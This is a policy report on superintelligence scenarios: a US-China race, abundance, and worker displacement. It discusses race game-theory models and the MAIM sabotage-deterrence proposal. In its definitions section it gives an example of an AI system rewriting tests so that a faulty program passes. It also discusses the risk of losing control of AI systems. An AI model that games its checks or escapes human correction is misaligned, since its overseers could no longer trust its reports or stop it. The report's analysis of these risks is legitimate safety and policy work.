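# Three scenarios for superintelligence: an arms race between states, abundance and peace, and companies displacing workers

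## What superintelligence means and what the three scenarios claim

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, from scientific research to running a company or planning a military campaign. Nobody has built such a system, but three expectations dominate the debate among governments, companies and researchers about what it would bring. Some expect states to race for superintelligence as they once raced for nuclear weapons. Others expect it to make the world rich, and also peaceful because rich countries would have less to fight over. Still others expect companies to use it in place of workers and keep the gains. Two or all three of these expectations could come true together.

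### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as capable humans. A single AGI system could draft a contract, repair a payroll program and interpret a patient's test results, each as well as a competent professional. Definitions vary, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a stricter one that compares AGI with the most competent humans. It also notes that a few writers think AGI has already arrived, while many others expect it within a decade.

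Superintelligence lies well beyond that. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, and today no human has a realistic chance against a good chess program. A superintelligent system would have a comparable advantage in law, engineering, persuasion and scientific research all at once. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) also includes economic effects in its definition, under which a superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognition and can bring about revolutionary advances across many industries. It is safer to treat intelligence and economic effects separately, because a machine might outthink every scientist alive and still have to wait for laboratories, factories and permits.

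An intelligence explosion is rapid progress caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. Suppose an AI system needs twelve months to design a successor that works twice as fast. If the next design problem is no harder, the successor solves it in six months and the system after that in three. The infinite series 12 + 6 + 3 + … adds up to 24 months. But if each problem is twice as hard as the one before, every generation takes twelve months and progress is steady. Much of the dispute about intelligence explosions is over which case is closer to the truth. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility seriously, but they name the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* among the strongest arguments against it. They also point out that AI could speed up its own development by improving software, improving chips or increasing chip production.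 Software could improve much faster than anyone can build a chip factory.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. If a programmer asks an AI system to get a faulty program through its tests, the system might rewrite the tests so that any program passes, instead of fixing the program. A colleague would probably notice and undo this, but perhaps nobody would catch a similar trick by a system far more capable than its supervisors. The worst case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.

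Compute is the chips and computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI. The most visible example is a data centre with tens of thousands of graphics processors. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's clusters of such processors, and China had 15 percent. Because chips are physical goods, a government can restrict their export more easily than the spread of ideas.

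### Where the idea comes from

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic argument about superintelligence. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Meeting that condition is now called the alignment problem.

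Good's argument is incomplete because a machine that is better than any one person at designing machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. Human progress comes from thousands of specialists with laboratories and budgets, and a single machine would have to outdo all of them together. The usual reply is that AI systems can be copied, so a developer with enough compute can run a hundred thousand copies of one good researcher. That answers the point about numbers but leaves open whether each improvement is harder to find than the last.

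The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wide public in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he also asked whether one project could come to dominate all others. If the step from human level to superintelligence takes days or weeks, a rival a few months behind has no time to catch up. The leader might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If the step takes decades, many projects are likely to advance side by side, and none would necessarily dominate.

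### "Super Intelligence" as an official American term

Since September 2026 the word has had a second, much looser meaning. President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that American documents would say "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence". An executive order followed on 29 September. In *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) traces the idea for the new name to July 2025, when Trump complained about the word "artificial".

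Trump's order defines superintelligence using the definition of AI already in US law, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). That definition describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans, which would include an email spam filter. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

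Usage has been uneven since. The White House web page *Lead the World in SI* lists the AI Action Plan of July 2025 as "America's SI Action Plan". China agreed to use the term in its talks with Washington, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Giella found both terms side by side on federal departments' pages.

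The loose sense makes some political statements hard to interpret. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as directed at one type of AI. Under the executive order's definition, the ban would also cover spam filters. Trump's slogan changed from "whoever wins AI, wins" in mid-September to "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins," the version Hendrix quotes. The later version is the central premise of the arms-race scenario if the term has its strict sense, but a remark about leadership in an industry if it has its official one. Because the scenarios concern machines far beyond the best humans, the rest of this report uses "superintelligence" in the strict sense and "AI" for everything else.

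### The three chains

In the arms-race scenario, if AGI quickly becomes superintelligence, the first state to get there might be able to find its rivals' missile submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence, and so cancel their nuclear deterrent. A rival that sees this coming cannot risk being second. It also cannot tell how far ahead the leader is, because AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so it assumes the worst and speeds up. The leader notices and speeds up as well. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. Bostrom and colleagues expect developers in a race to invest less in safety research, resist delays for testing, and pass over control methods that reduce performance. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues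 cite, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear power. Even if he is right, states could still race, because governments act on what they fear.

In the abundance scenario, machines can do research and most other work cheaply, so science and production both speed up. Bostrom and colleagues think economic growth rates could plausibly rise by several orders of magnitude. An economy that grows 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. At 30 percent it doubles in under three years, and at 300 percent in six months. With output on that scale there would be enough for everyone, and states would have less reason to fight over territory, oil or trade routes. Rendall and colleagues add that AI could help monitor arms control agreements, reduce the misperceptions that lead governments into wars, and perhaps let states make promises they cannot later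 break. The scenario's social assumptions are probably its weakest. Cheap production makes it possible for everyone to be rich, but somebody still has to distribute the goods, and states also fight over status, security and religion.

In the displacement scenario, companies replace workers once AI can do their jobs for less than their wages. A company that keeps its staff has higher costs than competitors that switch to AI, so even reluctant employers come under pressure to switch. Earlier machines also displaced workers, but most of those workers moved on to tasks that the machines could not do. This scenario assumes that AI able to do most intellectual work would also take the tasks that displaced workers would otherwise move to. Bostrom and colleagues allow one exception, for goods that buyers want because a human made them. Income then moves from workers to the owners of the models, chips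 and companies, and the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, falls. Suppose that workers receive 60 of every 100 dollars an economy produces. If AI triples output to 300 dollars while the labour share drops to 10 percent, workers receive 30 dollars, half of what they had before.

All three scenarios assume AI that can do most intellectual work, but they depend on it to different degrees. AGI would be enough to displace workers, and in many occupations a less capable system would do if it were cheap. An arms race can begin before AGI exists, as long as governments believe it is coming. Abundance requires the most, since machines would have to make discoveries, which would then have to get through procurement, construction and production. Sceptics expect much of the delay in these later stages.

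The scenarios share this premise but differ on who controls the systems, how rivals respond, and who receives the income. In the race scenario, governments usually control the systems, though at present companies build the leading ones. Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. Governments and companies might also both lose control, which Rendall and colleagues count among the chief dangers of a race. Rivals in a race match each other's pace, while the peaceful version of abundance needs them to reach agreements or lose interest in competing. Abundance for everyone also requires that the gains spread widely, whereas in the displacement scenario the systems' owners keep them. The scenarios can overlap. For example, a government could win a race with systems that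 private companies own, and those companies could lay off much of the workforce while average income rose sharply.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

Superintelligence in the strict sense does not yet exist. The strongest models work as agents, carrying a task through many steps on their own. Rendall and colleagues see the crucial role these agents now play in AI engineering as an early stage of the self-improvement loop. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

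METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much AI research the models perform. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the increase. The estimate of the pace is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

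A doubling of pace is far from an intelligence explosion, which would require the speed-up to keep growing. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

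### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast attaches a date or a probability to an event, while a scenario describes a path from stated assumptions to outcomes and need not include a probability. One forecast, from a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Segal attributes another to many leaders of AI companies, who think superintelligence could be three to five years away if models go on improving predictably with size, data and compute. Segal adds that it "is not a given" and that other researchers are more sceptical. Bostrom and colleagues instead assume that superintelligence will arrive this century, without offering proof that this is likely, and ask what good policy would look like if it did.

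The survey also included a conditional forecast. More than half of the participants thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Somebody who expects no such AI this century could still accept that judgement. The steps in a scenario are also conditional claims, such as that a lead gives power or that cheap goods make states less likely to fight, and they can be examined now.

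A scenario with many steps can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If a scenario has four steps and each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the probability of all four happening is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. Adding detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described. The three scenarios can also overlap, so their probabilities don't have to add up to 100 percent. A world with an arms race, enormous output and mass unemployment would count towards all three.

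## Why states might race to build superintelligence first

A state has reason to race for superintelligence if getting there first would give it power that its rivals could neither match nor take away. The usual argument is that a state with a lead in AI could put more and better AI systems to work on science and engineering, giving it a lead in research and then new weapons and faster economic growth. If these gains were large enough, the state would have a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". Fear of that outcome is enough to put pressure on rivals to speed up.

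### Aschenbrenner's case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best humans and working day and night. If they worked on military research, they might make a century of progress in less than ten years.

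Aschenbrenner draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had no great advantage in troops or tanks. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and through dust. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough during an intelligence explosion.

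Nuclear weapons would normally protect a weaker state from such a defeat, but Aschenbrenner doubts they would here. He imagines better ways of finding submarines, tiny drones that could sabotage nuclear forces, and automated factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Such factories would also speed up economic growth. He finds growth of tens of percent a year plausible once robots can do physical work, and within a decade the leader's economy would be far larger than its rivals'.

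Aschenbrenner expects China to compete hard once its leaders take AGI seriously, by outbuilding the United States in power supply and data centres and by stealing the algorithms. He does not expect a treaty to hold, because a state that secretly broke it might gain a decisive advantage. Cheating on the nuclear agreements of the 1980s would have gained a superpower very little, since those agreements left each side with thousands of warheads. He proposes that the United States and its allies get about two years ahead and use part of that lead to make the systems safe. Once they were clearly going to win, they would offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting rules on safety and proliferation.

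### How long a lead would last

The Gulf War coalition had spent years building its weapons and training with them, and Iraq had no nuclear deterrent. A state one year ahead in superintelligence would start with designs and would still have to build the equipment and train units to use it.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examines how states might convert AGI into geopolitical power. Stokes takes the arrival of AGI as given and argues that it would not automatically bring dominance. A state with AGI must find valuable tasks that the systems can do more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail to turn AGI into power. He describes five mechanisms by which AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China: economic growth and productive capacity, influence over the global information environment,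 new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. Some of these could weaken the country that gets AGI first, because a government struggling with a malfunctioning AI system or millions of newly unemployed voters may be unable to dominate other countries.

Stokes calls his method informed speculation. He writes about AI at about human level, while Aschenbrenner writes about AI far beyond it, which might also be far better at solving the problems of conversion. The CNAS report is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that the first state to reach AGI wins than to the same claim about superintelligence.

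In war, the enemy also adapts. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy institute, concludes that even a perfect intelligence would win few easy strategic victories because militaries compete with each other. AGI would face the same obstacles that already make decisive victory hard in wars between great powers. Policymakers who accept this have less reason for secrecy and haste.

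Manufacturing also limits a lead, because a better interceptor offers little protection until factories have made thousands of them. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, criticizes advocates of racing for treating the abilities of AI models as decisive and giving too little attention to energy, minerals, logistics and alliances. Aschenbrenner's answer is robot factories, but existing workers and machines would have to build the first ones, and by his own account China builds faster than the United States. A country slightly behind in AI but well ahead in manufacturing might therefore field the new weapons sooner.

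A rival could also catch up by stealing the leader's model. An AI model is a file, and Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that Chinese spies could get into American laboratories with little trouble. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Theft would not make the two sides quite equal, because a stolen model still needs chips to run on. China could run about a fifth as many copies of the same model as the United States, based on the shares of computing power that Segal reported for May 2025.

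*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, is the most systematic attempt to work out whether a lead in AI lasts. Sytsma modelled two blocs, a leader and a follower, that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Forces such as imitation and the spread of knowledge close the gap between the blocs, while others widen it. For example, wide use of AI generates experience that improves the technology, and higher income pays for more hardware. Sytsma gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months and ran the model 4,000 times, varying the strength of each force.

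After 20 simulated years, the follower was catching up in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income had grown to at least 100 times the follower's. In the rest, the gap was still widening, but the leader was on average only 30 percent richer. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. For example, AI progress is self-reinforcing, meaning that better AI directly speeds up the improvement of AI, in five-eighths of the range for that effect. Close to four in five runs with self-reinforcing progress produced a hundredfold gap, compared with only about one in twenty of the others. Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and stays under control, and both assumptions favour the leader. A lasting economic lead is therefore quite plausible if there is an intelligence explosion, but would be unusual without one.

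### The security dilemma

Governments will not know in advance whether an intelligence explosion is coming, so they cannot tell whether a rival's lead would fade or last. That uncertainty makes the security dilemma worse. Robert Jervis argued in his classic 1978 analysis that the dilemma is most severe when attack is easier than defence and when states cannot tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI may meet both conditions. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it will favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons. A data centre also looks much the same from outside whether its chips are used for drug research or missile guidance.

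The advice in the CNAS report illustrates the problem. Stokes recommends talks with Beijing about AGI, but he also recommends that Washington run an exercise on how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. American officials would see these steps as precautions, but a Chinese official who read about them could reasonably conclude that China should hurry and hide its progress.

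Advocates of racing often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A state that races wins if its rival holds back and avoids certain defeat if its rival races too. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did. A game model from RAND leads to a similar conclusion, that incentives will favour acceleration until states design ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the global risks.

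In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the prisoner's dilemma argument for racing and reject it. They think its supporters overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate the risks. They also argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma choose without seeing each other's move, but governments watch each other for years, so a state that speeds up because it fears a rival may cause that rival to race.

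In the laboratory experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and offered a chance to catch up. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The participants were not governments, but the result suggests that a rival's lead can push a player towards danger even if that player understands the risk.

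### The "Racing to the precipice" model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard mathematical account of how racing erodes safety. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*.

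A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, describes enmity as a comparison between a rival's victory and a disaster. A team with enmity 0 is as happy for the rival to win as to win itself, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

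Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*. By going just under that level it wins, and it avoids disaster with a probability of almost *s* − *d*, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *d* to it. If it stays behind, the leader wins and avoids disaster with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the trailing team. Overtaking pays if

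*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as *d*/*e* without tempting the trailing team to overtake. It still wins at that level, so it has no reason to choose a lower one. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader chooses the smaller of 1 and *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Enmity | Trailing team's safety | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
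|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |

In each row the trailing team chooses a safety level exactly 0.2 below the leader's. The leader would lose if it became any more careful, and the trailing team would gain nothing by becoming less careful. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. At enmity 1 the trailing team abandons safety because it has nothing to lose, and the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

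The formula partly supports Aschenbrenner, because a larger lead makes the winner safer. But the lead needed to rule out disaster falls with enmity, from 1 for complete enemies to 0.2 for teams with an enmity of 0.2. Reducing enmity has the same effect on safety as extending the lead, and the trailing side has less reason to resist it.

Armstrong and colleagues find that additional teams increase the danger, because the leader has to worry about its closest competitor, which is usually closer in a larger field. If teams' capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best team and the next is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. If the teams are complete enemies, the average chance of disaster rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five. They also find that the danger is greater when taking risks matters more than skill, because the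 leader's advantage in skill then protects it less.

More surprisingly, information about capabilities also increases the danger. If neither of the same two enemies knows its own capability or the other's, a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning only slightly. Each team then settles at a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. When both capabilities are public, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent, because the team that knows it is behind abandons its precautions and the leader has to respond.

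This does not mean that secrecy would make a real race safer, because the teams in the model choose only once and can't make agreements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. In this model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to sustain a deliberate slowdown in capability gains so that safety work can keep up. A plausible reason is that a firm cannot reward restraint it cannot see. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms can go on racing forever if the shared risk is low, but not if it is high.

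"Racing to the precipice" also treats the leader's advantage as fixed, so nobody can change it by spying, investing or sabotage. It leaves out war, and it assumes that one team's safety research does not help the others and that the losing team stops once somebody has won. Its assumption that zero safety makes disaster certain is severe, so its percentages are useful for comparing situations, such as a close race with one where the leader is far ahead, but not for estimating real danger.

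### When stopping is in a state's own interest

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. Critics replied that a state which stopped alone would give its rival the lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to examine that reply. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the institute, and another, Leonard Dung, also co-wrote both *Against racing to AGI* and the article by Rendall and colleagues, so these three critiques of racing are not independent.

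In this game, two states, a front-runner and a laggard, each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of experts. A state that pauses takes no such risk but is less likely to win. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to the loser, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when *W* = 1. If either state loses control of its AI, both lose *C*.

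Whether a state should pause depends mostly on *C*. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and the model's uncertainty parameter σ is 0.1. A state that races against a pausing rival then raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The formulas in the paper give these expected payoffs for one of the two states:

| What the states do | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
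|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

At *C* = 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At *C* = 3, each state does best by matching its rival. Each would keep to a mutual pause but would not pause alone, so the outcome depends on trust. At *C* = 10, pausing is better even if the rival races, because joining the race adds more danger than the improved chance of winning is worth.

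In general, a state prefers to join a rival's pause when

*C* ≥ *W* × *q* × (1 − exp(−(1 − *s*)/σ)) / (1 − *s*) − 1.

*s* is the probability that a racing winner stays in control, 0.85 in this example, and *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. For equal states, the threshold is about 1.6, while pausing alone becomes worthwhile at about 8.9. In other words, a mutual pause is stable if losing to the rival accounts for less than about 39 percent of the drop from victory to catastrophe. This share of the drop is the same quantity as enmity in the older model.

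A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If *W* falls to 0.7, the threshold for a mutual pause drops to about 0.8. Doubling σ to 0.2 has nearly the same effect, because racing then gives a less certain advantage. A gap between the states has mixed effects. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, it will pause even if its rival races once *C* reaches about 1.4, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard pauses only once *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

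The game shows that racing is not always rational, even for a selfish state facing a selfish rival. Root (2026) reached a compatible result for RAND in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finding that shared risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation as they accumulate.

However, the model makes favorable assumptions about a pause. When both states pause, one of them still wins and its superintelligence is perfectly safe, so each state's payoff is 0.5. A real moratorium would leave both without superintelligence, perhaps for decades. At *C* = 3, a state would keep to it only if it valued a world without superintelligence at more than 0.33, its payoff from racing while the other paused. The model also leaves out secret cheating, and Roussel and colleagues accept that verification problems could make a moratorium impractical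 even if it benefited both sides.

What governments believe *C* to be also matters. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing expert warnings, the creation of government AI safety institutes and a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. But public worry is weak evidence of how the few officials who would decide weigh that cost. Roussel and colleagues also concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

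### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

According to Rendall and colleagues, a state that races risks being overtaken by its rival, triggering a war, and losing control of the AI. A race has at most one winner, which may not be the state that started it. If the United States turns a loose competition into an all-out race, it also gives China a reason to speed up.

War could start through misjudgement. AI capability is hard to measure, so both sides might think they would win. A secret cyberattack could leave one of them weaker than it knew. A state that is losing ground might also hand launch decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union did in part with its "dead hand" system for automating nuclear retaliation. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so an AI race would raise the stakes in the dispute over the island, which already frightens both governments.

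A state might also attack a rival deliberately, to stop it before it builds superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues are cautious about this, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a visible intelligence explosion in a rival's data centres might seem at least as threatening as those missiles did. Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage short of war would deter both sides from trying to build superintelligence first.

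Unlike earlier arms races, a race to build superintelligence carries the risk of losing control of the technology. Racing leaves less time for alignment research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Even careful developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose ten developers independently assess a dangerous system, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 percent.

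Defenders of racing can accept all of this but reply that falling behind an authoritarian rival would be worse. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse orders, whereas robotic forces would obey a single leader, and AI systems could monitor every citizen for dissent. Bauschard reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world.

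In the two models, this reply corresponds to enmity close to 1. Anyone who thinks a rival's permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction has reason to accept a large risk of disaster to prevent it. Whether tyranny is that bad is a value judgement that no model can settle. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare this view with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

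The reply also depends on factual claims that are easier to dispute. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. They also question whether Washington would use its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner's plan requires, given how little concern the Trump administration has shown for alignment. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks why anyone should assume that Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. Most importantly, the reply assumes that racing reduces the chance that the authoritarian state builds superintelligence first. Racing could instead bring about that outcome if a rival that was moving slowly speeds up in response, or if the rival steals what the leader builds.

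## Whether nuclear deterrence is a good model for superintelligence

Nuclear deterrence depends on secure retaliation. Each superpower in the Cold War knew that if it attacked, the other could destroy it in a second strike, as Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. Nuclear states keep some of their weapons on submarines and mobile launchers so that no surprise attack can destroy them all. Deterrence is also easier because rivals can roughly count each other's missiles and see an attack coming, and because the threshold for retaliation, a nuclear launch, is unmistakable.

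Deterrence of this kind can protect even a weak state. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon gives the example of North Korea. Its population is 7 percent of America's and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous. Before 1945, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to protect it.

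### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for applying deterrence to superintelligence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance through AI. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, introduced it in the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. MAIM needs no treaty, unlike an earlier proposal that involved attacking data centres. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that in 2023 the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

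The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the reasoning. A state that builds superintelligence could use it against its rivals if it keeps control of the system, and every state is in danger if it loses control. The rivals are worse off in both cases, so they have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. A state that foresees the sabotage has less reason to start.

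Even a small lead could cause alarm if AI takes over AI research. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks imagines a company with about 200 human researchers that gains 100,000 AI researchers, each working at 100 times human speed. If speed can fully substitute for numbers, the AI researchers would be equivalent to 10 million human ones.

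Sabotage could range from mild to severe, and strategists call these levels the rungs of an escalation ladder. Espionage is the lowest rung, and states already practise it. The next rungs are covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training, then attacks on the power supply around a data centre, and finally military strikes on the data centre itself. Hendrycks thinks such strikes would be unnecessary because cutting the power would be enough. A state that starts low on the ladder gives its rival a warning and time to back down.

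Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM could arise by itself, because states already have the motive and the means, but that it would be more stable under certain conditions:

- States tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond.
- They build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would harm few people.
- They avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance.
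- They gradually add inspections and other ways to verify what a rival is doing.

For the last of these, Hendrycks points to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let each other fly over and photograph their territory.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also covers nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and adding safeguards against misuse. Competitiveness means using AI in the armed forces, making more chips at home in case China invades Taiwan, writing laws for AI agents and reducing the economic disruption from automation. Nonproliferation can conflict with MAIM, because a rival cannot watch a laboratory that keeps out every spy. Hendrycks accepts this and does not want companies to try to keep out a superpower's spies.

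### Preemption instead of retaliation

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which each superpower could destroy the other. But under MAD, states threaten to retaliate against an attacker, while under MAIM they threaten to stop a project before it produces anything to attack with. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

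Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised MAIM in a RAND commentary, and Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. In his view, MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War stayed cold because neither side could gain from striking first, but under MAIM both sides would always be ready to strike first.

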